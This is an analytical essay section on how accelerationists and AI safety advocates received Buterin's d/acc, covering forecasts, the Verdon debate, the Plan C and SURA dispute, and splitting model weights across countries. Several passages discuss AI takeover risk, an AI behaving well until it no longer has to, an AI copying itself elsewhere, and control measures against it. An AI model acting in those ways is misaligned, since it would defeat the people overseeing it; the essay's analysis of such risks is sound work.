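Wiblin doubted that the interfaces would arrive in time, since he expected them to take longer than the five or ten years in which dangerous AI might come. He also doubted that a human-AI combination could compete with AI alone. He compared it to an aircraft built around a bird, which would only slow the aircraft down. Companies and countries would therefore face pressure to remove the human.

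Buterin replied that flight is an easy goal to specify, whereas much of human intelligence evolved to handle complicated social life. Developers also train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, so in a sense they are already building it around human intelligence. This is a fair reason to think that humans have something useful to contribute at first, but it doesn't show that they would still be useful after AI had learned it. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually remove human minds, or even consciousness, from the economy.

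Merging with AI through an implant might let people improve and repair their own minds, but it would also give hackers a way in. Someone connected to a disloyal AI might be easier to control than someone who could switch off the computer and leave. The connection would be safe only if people already had secure hardware and trustworthy AI, so merging can't replace either one as a defense. It makes more sense as a way for people to keep making important decisions in a world that has already survived superintelligence.

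### Rollout time and AI progress

Delay can answer the objection that defenses take too long to install, if people use the time. Suppose a country installs clean-air equipment over ten years, the equipment cuts spread in each fitted room by Buterin's factor of 4, and infections occur evenly across rooms. Suppose too that his other two measures already work perfectly, so each case of a disease infects 4 people instead of 18.

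| Years into the rollout | Rooms fitted | Infections per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.0 |

Starting with crowded rooms would help, but a program that will eventually stop an epidemic may do very little in its first year. Other defenses, such as new cryptography, will also take years.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors never treated 2027 as certain, and later added a note that it had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Buterin noted in 2025 that the length of task AI could do alone was doubling about every seven months, and that at this rate it would reach the length of a human career in the mid-2030s. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of a closely related measure at about four months. METR had rated one of that spring's models at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its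 tests can measure. A career is about 80,000 working hours, a little over twelve doublings from 16 hours. Those doublings would take about seven years at the seven-month rate and four years at the four-month rate, if the trend continued so far beyond anything METR has measured.

In November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI is accelerating AI research, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Kokotajlo's baseline forecast now puts the intelligence explosion in 2027, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thinks people have changed their forecasts too much. He agrees that humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027, but he also tells readers to prepare for life still being mostly normal in 2029.

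Even if AI became capable that quickly, people might not use it immediately. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives only a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Slow adoption would delay Buterin's sensors and filters, but it would also delay the robots and factories that Consensus-1 needed. It would protect much less against hacking and persuasion, which an AI can carry out with the computers and phones people already have.

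If Mowshowitz's calmer case is right, d/acc has a few years to secure important software and start work on buildings. If Christiano's fears come true in 2027, most of Buterin's physical defenses won't exist yet, and survival will depend mainly on whether the leading AIs are trustworthy and whether anyone can stop them.

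## How accelerationists and technology investors received it

The engineers and investors who could build Buterin's defenses will largely determine how soon they exist. Many of them admired Andreessen's manifesto or had put "e/acc" after their names online. They had reason to like d/acc, because it too was an argument for building, but they also had reason to suspect it was precaution in friendlier language.

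### A subspecies of e/acc

When the essay came out in 2023, a commentator for the cryptocurrency news site Unchained placed Buterin closer to the accelerationists than to the effective altruists, many of whom wanted AI to slow down. The commentator quoted Buterin's description of d/acc as "a subspecies of e/acc", but more selective and intentional, and stressed that the "d" did not stand for deceleration.

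Buterin sought readers in both camps. In his acknowledgments, he thanked Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm a16z, and Eli Dourado, an economist who writes about how to speed up growth. He also thanked Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent in warning that AI could cause human extinction. These readers did not necessarily agree with him.

His main complaint about e/acc as an economic program was that many markets are natural monopolies, in which one supplier ends up with the whole market because its size lets it offer a cheaper or better product. If AI is one of these markets, a free market won't keep power spread out. He also disliked the movement's enthusiasm for military technology.

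a16z has gone on giving him a platform. Its cryptocurrency arm hosted him in March 2026 for a debate, which the firm's main podcast repeated in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). In May the firm posted a conversation in which Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. This is close to d/acc without the word "acceleration". The invitations are only mild evidence of agreement, since a firm that invests in cryptocurrency has plenty of other reasons to talk to a co-founder of Ethereum.

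### The debate between Verdon and Buterin

In March, Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who writes as Beff Jezos. Verdon used to work at Google and now runs Extropic, a computing hardware company. According to the topic list in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the debate opened with about half an hour mostly on thermodynamics and civilization, followed by four minutes on the core disagreement and a comparison of e/acc with d/acc. The speakers spent about 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, and about eight on whether to slow AI. They then discussed autonomous agents, and cryptocurrency as a way to build trust between people and AI systems.

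Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z crypto, was one of the two other participants. He has also recorded an episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause*.

According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a third-hand account of the exchange, Verdon sees broad technological acceleration as the best antidote to monopoly. If many companies race, none can keep its lead for long because competitors soon catch up. A rule that slows the race may protect the company in front.

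According to Coinlive, Buterin named two dangers. One is proliferation, in which someone gets a very powerful technology and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The other, which worries him more, is the permanent tyranny he had warned of in 2023, in which AI could stop dissent before it forms.

Reducing one of these dangers tends to increase the other, which largely explains why the two men disagree. Verdon's remedy of spreading AI widely is a good protection against a permanent dictator, the danger Buterin fears more, but it also increases proliferation. Strict licensing limits proliferation but makes a permanent dictator more likely. Buterin can reject both approaches only if defenses improve enough to make widely available AI tolerable, so his position depends on those defenses in a way that Verdon's doesn't.

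Recent events partly support Verdon. Competition has kept open models within months of closed ones in hacking ability, and no single company has dominated the market. But as Buterin would point out, this also spreads hacking skills before defenders have finished fixing vulnerabilities.

### Four years or four hundred

Buterin told Verdon that he doesn't oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do). Coinlive reports that he thought reaching AGI in eight years instead of four would be safer and worth the delay, but that a delay of four hundred years would be unacceptable.

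This may sound like splitting the difference, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose that advanced AI would bring extra benefits spread evenly over *N* years, that a delay of *T* years loses the first *T* years of them, and that a catastrophe loses them all. If the chance of catastrophe without any delay is 10%, about what Buterin estimated in 2023, then delay is worthwhile when it brings that chance below

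1 − 0.9 ÷ (1 − *T* ÷ *N*)

| Years of benefit that count | Risk must fall below, for a 4-year delay | Risk must fall below, for a 400-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2% | Never worthwhile |
| 1,000 | 9.6% | Never worthwhile |
| 1,000,000 | Just under 10% | 9.96% |

An accelerationist who thinks mostly about people alive today will want a large gain in safety before giving up four years of medical progress. Someone who looks a thousand years ahead would accept that delay for a very small gain, but would still refuse to wait four hundred years. Buterin's answer fits this middle row well. In the bottom row, even a four-century delay would be worth a tiny reduction in risk. To call that delay unacceptable, Buterin must give extra weight to people living now or think so long a halt would itself be dangerous, and he probably does both.

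The calculation leaves out the people alive today whom a catastrophe would kill. Including them strengthens the case for delay, particularly in the top row.

Buterin also questioned whether humanity is able to choose the eight-year path. That is a large concession in a debate about whether anyone can steer acceleration, and it came before the similar pessimism that Dobler reported in November. A few days after that report, Buterin welcomed a slowdown in building data centers. Anyone who had suspected that d/acc was a slower form of precaution could reasonably feel vindicated, at least about AI. Buterin's defense is that he wants a temporary delay for specific purposes, but nothing in d/acc fixes the length of that delay at four years.

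### Choosing a direction

The accelerationists' most general objection is that nobody knows enough to choose which technologies to favor. Verdon also has a low opinion of politicians, who would probably do the choosing. In remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, he said they win elections by speaking well on television rather than by showing they can spend taxpayers' money efficiently, and he contrasted them with Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. He credits Bezos with using the "techno-capital machine" to give people what they want, such as fast deliveries.

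Bezos gave his customers what they wanted, and they could tell whether their parcels had arrived. Verdon's argument works for products like this, whose buyers get the benefit and notice it, but it doesn't cover clean air or the maintenance of free software.

Buterin returned to the question of direction on 9 February 2026, in a post on X about Ethereum and AI. Coinspeaker (2026) quotes him as saying that both Ethereum and his view of AGI are about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow". He wanted people to be able to use AI models privately, run them on their own machines and check their behavior with cryptography. He also wanted AI agents to be able to pay each other, post security deposits and settle disputes without a central company.

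A deposit is a simple protection against cheating. If an agent can gain $100 by cheating and other people catch half of all cheats, a deposit of more than $200 makes cheating unprofitable on average. But a deposit works only when somebody can catch the cheat and the deposit is larger than the possible gain, so it suits ordinary trade much better than catastrophes. A payment system for AI agents also makes them more useful, including to people who want them to act with no human involved, so Verdon would have little reason to object to it. The post clearly calls for a direction, but part of that direction is just faster adoption of AI on Ethereum.

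In the March debate, Buterin also criticized what he called extremely imbalanced acceleration, in which some people build advanced technology while others in the same city have nowhere to live. He argued that more computing power can't speed up the kinds of progress that depend on paying attention to people's circumstances. This criticism is about what a society chooses to work on, and it would apply even if AI posed no danger.

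Some accelerationists deny that there is any choice to make, because they see technological growth as a natural process. A commenter on *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, objected that if everything is part of nature, then so are altruists and regulators, and e/acc supporters need to explain where they come from. One could add that regulators are only worth fighting if they can slow technology down, in which case people do have some influence over its course. An accelerationist can still answer that obstructing technology is easier than steering it. That is true, and the history of nuclear power in America rather supports it, but solar power shows that people have sometimes managed to steer technology.

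### Whether markets would keep AI safe

Buterin makes an exception to acceleration for superintelligence, but e/acc supporters doubt that he needs one. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the two sides differ mainly on whether markets align AI, meaning that competition for customers pushes companies to build AI that does what people want. The commenter adds that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value.

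The market argument works well for faults that customers can see, because people don't keep paying for an assistant that deletes their files. It works badly for an AI that behaves well until it no longer has to, because its customers would be satisfied up to that point. It also works badly for harm to people who never bought anything. The argument from consciousness is weaker still. It gives people a reason to avoid a worse future, but that reason won't prevent one unless whoever is in control shares the value and acts on it.

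*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* raises a problem for both debaters. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and blockchains don't change the fact that very few companies design them, manufacture them or own enough of them. If votes are counted by tokens, voters can also lose control to whoever buys the most tokens, possibly the same AI companies they hoped to restrain. A vote may also take weeks while AI developers move on. The article also criticizes the idea that competition spreads power by itself, since the internet decentralized information for a while before a handful of platforms recentralized it.

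### An exception for AI

Buterin's exception for AI also needs a regulator to enforce it. Accelerationists think this concedes too much, because the regulator will find other things to regulate. Marc Andreessen's view of AI makes the exception look especially arbitrary. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) discusses why people should think of AI as code and how today's worries resemble the old debates over nuclear power. If AI is only code, a limit on AI is a limit on software, and it is hard to see where such limits would stop. Buterin replies that AI may be a new kind of mind, so the two men's disagreement over regulation begins with a disagreement about what AI is.

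In a debate with Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns for strict limits, Verdon seems to have agreed that some technologies might have to be banned. A viewer who found the first hour "insufferable" reported this in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, writing that Verdon avoided Leahy's questions for some time before agreeing. The viewer says he is closer to e/acc in practice, so he had no obvious reason to invent this.

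If Verdon does accept that, he also needs someone to decide what to ban and to enforce the ban. The slippery-slope objection would then apply to his position as well as Buterin's, though less often to his. Their remaining disagreement would be about whether to ban superintelligence. That question depends on evidence and is much easier to argue about than whether all limits lead to stasis.

### A movement that lost its audience

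By 2026, fewer people argued for e/acc. *The slow death of the accelerationist* describes the movement as mostly dead and rarely mentioned on Twitter or the popular technology podcasts. The essay dates its peak to the summer of 2024, when believing in AI still set a person apart. After that, AI became an ordinary part of people's work. Students who had raved about each new model began to dread the job market, and founders found that anybody could copy their products. People lost interest in the accelerationists, though nobody had refuted them.

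The commenter who raised the problem about nature thinks e/acc faded because its supporters got what they wanted, a technology industry free to build without regulation. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues nearly the opposite, that the accelerationists badly damaged their own cause by backing Donald Trump. In both accounts, the movement's fortunes came to depend much more on politics than on thermodynamics.

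Buterin had presented d/acc as an alternative to e/acc, so it got less attention as people lost interest in e/acc. a16z's summary of the Andreessen interview covers e/acc's roots in thermodynamics but doesn't mention d/acc. That omission is consistent with indifference, though a short summary is poor evidence of what Andreessen thinks. The loss of interest in e/acc could also have helped d/acc, since engineers who had tired of unlimited optimism might be more receptive to the idea that they should choose their projects with care.

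### Economists of progress at Devcon

Writers who favor growth and markets but don't belong to e/acc also took part in discussions of d/acc. In November 2024, Buterin and others organized a day on d/acc at Devcon, Ethereum's main conference for developers. It ended with a half-hour discussion between Buterin, Dourado and the economist Robin Hanson (Devcon, *d/acc closing panel*, 2024). Buterin had earlier listed Hanson among the more positive respondents to Andreessen's manifesto.

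Hanson is best known for work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Buterin praises such markets in his essay. The plan for Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* listed Shayne of Polymarket, a large prediction market, as a confirmed speaker.

Prediction markets partly answer the objection that nobody can choose defensive technologies in advance, because officials could use traders' estimates instead of claiming special foresight. Hanson has long proposed using such markets to choose policies. For example, traders could bet on whether a city will have a severe influenza season within five years, in one market that counts only if the city funds clean air and another that counts only if it doesn't. Bets in the market whose condition isn't met are refunded. If a contract paying $1 for a severe season costs 30 cents in the first market and 40 cents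 in the second, traders think funding clean air goes with a ten-percentage-point lower chance of a severe season.

Prediction market prices could mislead, because a city that funds clean air may already be richer or healthier than others. The method also fails for the worst dangers, because a contract that pays out if humanity dies is worthless to its owner, so nobody has a reason to trade it at a price that reflects the risk. Prediction markets might help people choose between two kinds of air filter, but people can't use them to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

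### Startups and a widening label

Entrepreneur First, an investor that backs people before they have a company, turned d/acc into a startup program called "def/acc". According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to his 2024 interview with Buterin for 80,000 Hours, participants receive living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders and ideas. In exchange, Entrepreneur First gets an option to invest $250,000 in the resulting company. It then spends another 12 weeks helping the founders prepare to raise money from other investors, in London or San Francisco. The program extended its deadline for people inspired by the interview.

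These terms make "defensive" difficult to apply as a test. Many people have no product when Entrepreneur First admits them, so it can judge their intentions but not their technology. The option gives it a second chance to refuse, once there is a company to assess. After that, customers influence what a startup does more than the label does. If a startup detects intruders in computer networks, its best customer may be an army, and a founder with salaries to pay will find it hard to turn down that business.

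Venture capitalists also need the companies they own shares in to become valuable, so they favor security software for large firms or sensors that governments buy in bulk over repairs to PHP or a trial of far-UVC lamps. Much of the work they favor would probably have been funded without def/acc. The philosophy therefore adds most when it draws in a founder who would otherwise have built something else, an effect that can't be measured by counting companies.

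Ethereum's developers have taken up the label more broadly. The themes of the Devcon day included protection from pandemics, physical resilience and cryptography as a security technology, all of which fit Buterin's four areas easily. They also included decentralized AI, longevity, and technology that connects to the brain. Extending life is a form of defense only in a loose sense, and decentralized AI is useful to attackers too. A year later, the organizers of the Devconnect conference in Argentina gave d/acc another full day, and imToken, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, explained to its users how Ethereum was using the idea to change how it presents itself.

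At these events, people stretched "defensive" less to cover weapons than to cover whatever Ethereum's developers already hoped to build. This is the more comfortable direction, but if the word covers life extension, payments by AI agents and air filters, it no longer helps investors choose among them.

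## How AI safety advocates received it

Buterin's 2023 essay also won over many people who feared AI. When Rob Wiblin introduced it to 80,000 Hours listeners the next year, he said it might be the only thing that Marc Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, a Twitter account that warns about AI, had both shared with approval. By November 2026, Buterin was publicly arguing with one of his heroes over whether the companies most worried about AI should keep building it.

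### Early praise and early doubts

Buterin thought the essay pleased both camps because he took each camp's worst fear seriously. One camp feared that AI would kill everyone, and the other feared that people would prevent this by giving some organization total power that nobody could then escape.

A remark by Wiblin in the same interview suggests another reason. He and Buterin both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10%, which Wiblin called "almost a maximally inconvenient probability". He would speed up if the chance were one in 1,000, because the benefits would far outweigh the risk, and he thought carrying on would be crazy if it were one in two. Between 1% and 10%, he found it very unclear what to do. D/acc suits people in that range because they can start building defenses before they decide how fast AI should advance. People who think the danger is much greater have less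 use for it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen praised the essay for not being "a totalizing vision". He thinks doctrines built on a single principle, such as Marxism-Leninism and e/acc's faith in markets, are attractive as models but tend to work horribly in practice. He liked that Buterin used markets without worshipping them, and cared about safety and fairness without making either the only goal.

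Nielsen objected that Buterin says the pursuit of profit won't produce the right technologies but doesn't specify what changes to markets would. Nielsen mentioned the price of carbon as a comparison. A carbon price works because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so officials can measure emissions and charge for them. Nobody has a similar unit for defense. Buterin's later proposals on liability only partly answer the objection, because they would make people pay for harm but wouldn't pay anyone to clean the air in a school or maintain PHP.

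In March 2025, a LessWrong reader raised a related doubt about whether anyone would still be practicing d/acc in the year 2200, since it relies on people choosing to build protective, decentralized technology and on others admiring them for it. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted for centuries, but few ideas do, and people tend to abandon a norm once it becomes too burdensome to follow. The reader would rather leave later generations with incentives than with a culture.

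This is a weakness if d/acc has to last forever. It matters less if the main danger is a transition of a few decades, because some of the results would outlast the enthusiasm. For example, a proof that an operating system is secure still holds after the developers lose interest. But somebody still has to maintain the system, which again raises Nielsen's question about who pays.

### Stopping, negotiating or staying ahead

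By late 2026, some prominent safety researchers gave estimates well outside Wiblin's inconvenient range. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and easily as they could. He had until recently been head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and management they would need to slow down more later.

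By then Buterin also welcomed a slower pace, so he and the safety advocates argued less about speed and more about what a worried person should do while nobody else slows down. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants employees of AI companies to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the little effort put into it, because many employees want to do the right thing and companies fear losing them.

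Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and was a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave a stricter version of this advice a name so that he could argue against it. He called it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz quotes his definition, which makes three demands of anyone who takes alignment (getting an AI to want what people want) seriously:

- **Companies** must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
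- **Employees** should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.
- **Countries** should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect a rival such as China to carry on.

Alexander prefers what he calls Plan A, after a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) calls the scenario a wish list and a road map, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. It starts from a world similar to the one in *AI 2027* and runs to 2040. In the scenario, America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to. The plan depends on a joint system with China for regulating AI.

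According to Alexander, Kokotajlo meant the scenario to set a minimum standard for other proposals, so anyone who proposes a ban on data centers, or weaker rules to compete with China, should be able to describe a future at least as good. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz recommended reading the scenario but did not endorse it as written. In the dispute over SURA, Alexander uses "Plan A" more broadly to mean any plan that works toward a global pause.

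Plan C is his name for what happens without one. Vitalik Buterin summarizes it in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the leading companies agree on a pause among themselves. (There may be only one of them.)
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
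4. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

The pause in step 2 covers only the leaders. EconoTimes describes them as pushing for a worldwide halt, which would make Plan C much more like Plan A than it is in Buterin's summary.

### Alexander's case for a fallback

In Mowshowitz's summary of *Against SURA*, Alexander concedes that Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. Plan A needs public alarm, educated politicians and technology for checking that countries keep their promises, while Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people all resign in protest, Plan A may become a little more likely, but the careless companies will be leading if the world has to fall back on Plan C.

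A simple formula shows what this depends on. If *p* is the chance of a global pause, *A* the chance that people survive with one, and *C* the chance that they survive without one, then

overall chance of survival = *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *p* is 20%, *A* is 95% and *C* is 70%, the total is 75%, which matches Alexander's estimate of a 25% chance of doom. The three separate figures are only illustrations. Now suppose a campaign of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 30% and does some damage to Plan C.

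| Chance of survival under Plan C before the campaign | How far it can fall before the campaign does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 70% | 3.6 percentage points |
| 50% | 6.4 percentage points |
| 10% | All the way to zero |

So most of the dispute is about how likely Plan C is to work. Someone who thinks it is nearly hopeless loses almost nothing by ruining it, and Alexander accepts that SURA makes more sense on that assumption. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander said that a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

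Alexander explained that his figure was for a much better world than he expects. That makes it more reasonable but less useful in an argument about what to do now. People would actually fall back on the ordinary version of Plan C, and his overall estimate suggests he is considerably less confident in that version.

### What Mowshowitz accepts and rejects

Mowshowitz published his reply on 2 November. He thinks the need for a fallback is Alexander's strongest point, and he agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes. But he doesn't think it follows that each person or group has to. Some people in a movement can campaign for a pause while others do safety research inside companies, so that neither group has to attempt both jobs and do them badly.

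He also doubts that SURA hurts Plan C much in practice. He agrees that it would if every careful employee left at once, but a few public resignations might frighten the remaining managers into taking more care. He is unsure whether the effect is positive or negative, though he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even with Plan C. If so, the chance in the left column of the table above would rise, and the campaign would be worthwhile however much anyone trusts the fallback.

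The table can't settle whether it is morally wrong to build something that might kill everyone. Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong in itself, although he doesn't normally reason from strict duties. He says a person might still decide to do it after weighing the consequences, but shouldn't pretend it is innocent. He completely rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. He was also appalled that Alexander compared working at an AI company with using its products, since one subscription adds very little to the danger.

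On the chances of Plan C, he shares Alexander's picture of what success would look like. Developers would string together imperfect safety methods for long enough that AI could take over the research on alignment. But he lists several ways for this to fail:

- The methods may not work even when people apply them well.
- They may work in principle, but the laboratories, at their present standard, would probably make a mess of them.
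- The AI may turn out aligned, and people may still have no good plan for what to do with it.

In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz opposes handing the future over to AI, but he thinks that once somebody has built a superintelligence, every known alternative looks even worse in some way. This is close to Buterin's fear in 2023 of a world where friendly machines run everything and keep people as pets. Step 4 of Plan C is to release an aligned AI into the world, and neither man would regard that as the end of the problem.

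Mowshowitz also disputes Alexander's description of SURA as a consensus among rationalists and effective altruists, the two communities where much of the worry about AI began. He says that even a weak version of it is a minority view there, and that the practical differences between him and Alexander are smaller than they look.

### Buterin's objection to Plan C

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin focuses less on the odds and bases his argument on Alexander's own writing from the 2010s. He claims only "medium confidence" in any of it, and he calls Alexander one of his top five heroes since his teens.

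He starts from a moral rule he found in those essays: treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. In *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, Alexander had applied it to argument. He called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Alexander considered violence and rhetoric symmetric because they work equally well for anyone. With symmetric weapons, the better side wins only if it happens to be stronger.

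Buterin adds that most people in a conflict believe they are the better side, often with good reason. His example is the bitcoin block size war, a dispute among bitcoin's users over how many transactions the network should handle at once. He quotes a Chinese podcast's description of it as a collision between two ideals, both of them right. If ordinary conflicts are like this, a person who shows no mercy because he is right behaves much like someone who is merely selfish.

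A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon because it gives power to whoever holds it. Buterin compares Alexander's Plan C with a post by the American technology entrepreneur Suhail, which he calls openly domineering and jingoistic. Alexander's plan is thoughtful and reluctant, but Buterin says that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". The reasoning in both plans is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

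If several companies adopt Plan C, they are racing each other. EconoTimes reports that Buterin worries companies that all call themselves safety-minded would start to see a rival's speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. The leader's advantage would also shrink, and Plan C needs a long lead because the winner has only that time for step 3. Habryka and Alexander were arguing about a lead of six to twelve months. If the top three companies stay within three months of each other and can't agree to pause, the winner gets three months at most.

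Alexander could answer that companies aren't interchangeable. If one spends more on safety and tells the truth about its failures, its victory would be better than a rival's, no matter who says so. This is a fair reply, but each company will apply the rule "the most careful company should win" in its own favor. The rule would need an outside judge, such as the independent evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit.

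Another concern is that careful companies might not accept a brake. Wiblin complained that Anthropic had quietly circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to one court in Washington. Officials would have to prove an imminent danger and show that nothing milder would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic may have had decent reasons for wanting judges to check officials. But Plan C relies on such a company to stop itself when it has the most to lose by stopping.

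Buterin traces all this to a shift among the Bay Area's AI thinkers from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, large-coalition thinkers look for terms that nearly everyone could accept, while small-coalition thinkers ask which few people can be trusted to win. Nielsen had noticed something similar in 2023, when he wrote that anyone who justifies building human-level AI by asking "what if China did it first?" has already given up a lot of their agency to a system larger than any person.

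Buterin's rule doesn't quite lead to SURA either. If everyone stopped when they believed their work might kill everyone, the race would end, so the rule passes his test easily. Alexander worries about what happens when only conscientious people follow it. Buterin offers SURA as just one option for an employee who thinks the work is too dangerous. EconoTimes lists two gentler options, moving to work that purely benefits society or leaving the field with dignity.

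### Alexander's analogies and Pace's

Alexander replied that he had favored bargaining all along. A pause that includes governments is his first choice, and a pause among the companies that care about alignment is his second. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree. He denies that the next step should then be to press the better side into surrendering, and he offers four analogies, which Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes in full:

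- He thinks American party politics is vicious, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask them to drop out halfway through an election.
- War is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons together, but none to do so while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter, but if good people left it, bad people would dominate the public square.

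Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the main thing, and he offers four of his own. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. In another, the smoke from more than 100 nuclear explosions would kill everyone on Earth. One country secretly builds enough bombs to threaten this, and another races to make the same threat first. In each case, Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the first party should reward the second or punish it too.

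He also imagines a social network so addictive that its users die, and an equally deadly rival whose founders plan to fix it once everyone has joined. In his last example, which is barely an analogy, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. He asks whether an employee should stay.

Pace is right that Alexander's four comparisons leave out the risk that an AI built by careful people could still escape their control. Ukraine's army doesn't become more likely to kill all Ukrainians as it grows stronger, and a Democratic victory doesn't risk ending all elections by accident. The nuclear comparison is the closest, because bombs can also go off by mistake, but a country that keeps its old weapons isn't inventing a more dangerous one every few months.

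Pace's first two examples, however, are about a government that has already defeated one conspiracy and has the power to deal with the next. Alexander is asking what to do when no such government has acted. Pace's examples are good arguments for regulating careful companies as strictly as careless ones, but they are less useful to an employee who expects no regulation.

For that employee, a lot depends on how much one more competitor speeds up the others. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a careless one 40%. The risk is 40% if the careful company drops out, but averages 25% if it stays and wins half the time. Staying is therefore better unless competition makes both companies rush enough to add more than 15 percentage points to the risk from each. Nobody has measured that effect. Mowshowitz thinks racing obviously uses up valuable time, and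 wants people to debate how much.

### Dividing a model among countries

Buterin still wants to respond to the race by spreading defensive AI so widely that no organization has a decisive advantage. He also asks how someone more worried about superintelligence than he is, and more opposed to open weights, could act on the ethics he admires in Alexander. His "transparent sandbox" seems meant for such a person. EconoTimes reports that it would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions, making it harder for any one organization to control the full set.

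The simplest way to do this is to give each country some of the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation that every input passes through. The first country runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. If any country refuses, the model doesn't run. But each would own a working piece of the model and might be able to train a replacement for the rest.

Cryptographers have a stronger method. They replace each weight with random-looking numbers that add up to it, and give one number to each country. For example, a weight of 7 could become 12, −9 and 4. None of the three numbers reveals the 7. To multiply the weight by 3, each country multiplies its own number by 3, and the results (36, −27 and 12) add up to 21. The countries have to exchange messages for the steps that aren't simple sums, which makes the method slow.

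Distance adds delay, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to cross 10,000 kilometers of optical fiber. If three countries that far apart each held a third of the model's layers, every token would take at least 150 milliseconds, so an answer of 10,000 tokens would take at least 25 minutes. The cryptographic method, with one exchange for each of 100 layers, would take about 14 hours to produce the same answer. This would be too slow for a commercial product but tolerable for a few important experiments. The delay would also give human observers time to read a dangerous model's output as the model wrote it.

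Splitting the weights would fix much of what Buterin dislikes about Plan C. The winner couldn't secretly use the AI for itself, because the other countries could see and refuse each use. Thieves, or an AI trying to copy itself elsewhere, would have to break into several places.

Some difficulties remain:

- Whoever trains the model has all the weights to begin with and could keep a copy, unless the countries also train it together, which would be slower still.
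- Any country could stop the model to extract a favor. This is the problem that the three signatures create for the soft pause, though here only one model would go dark.
- The arrangement does nothing about rivals outside it.
- Splitting a model doesn't make it aligned. If all the countries agree to take its advice and the advice is treacherous, they will follow it together.

It also moves Buterin partway back toward the international consortium he warned against in 2023. A consortium in which every member has a veto is much less alarming than one with a single director, but its members could still agree to exclude everyone else.

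### Open weights and central control

Buterin and most of his critics in the safety movement agree that superintelligence could kill everyone and that a race is a bad way to build it. Mowshowitz's newsletter of 4 December lists Buterin's answer to Alexander under the line "Maybe you should stop". Buterin and these critics disagree about what should replace the race.

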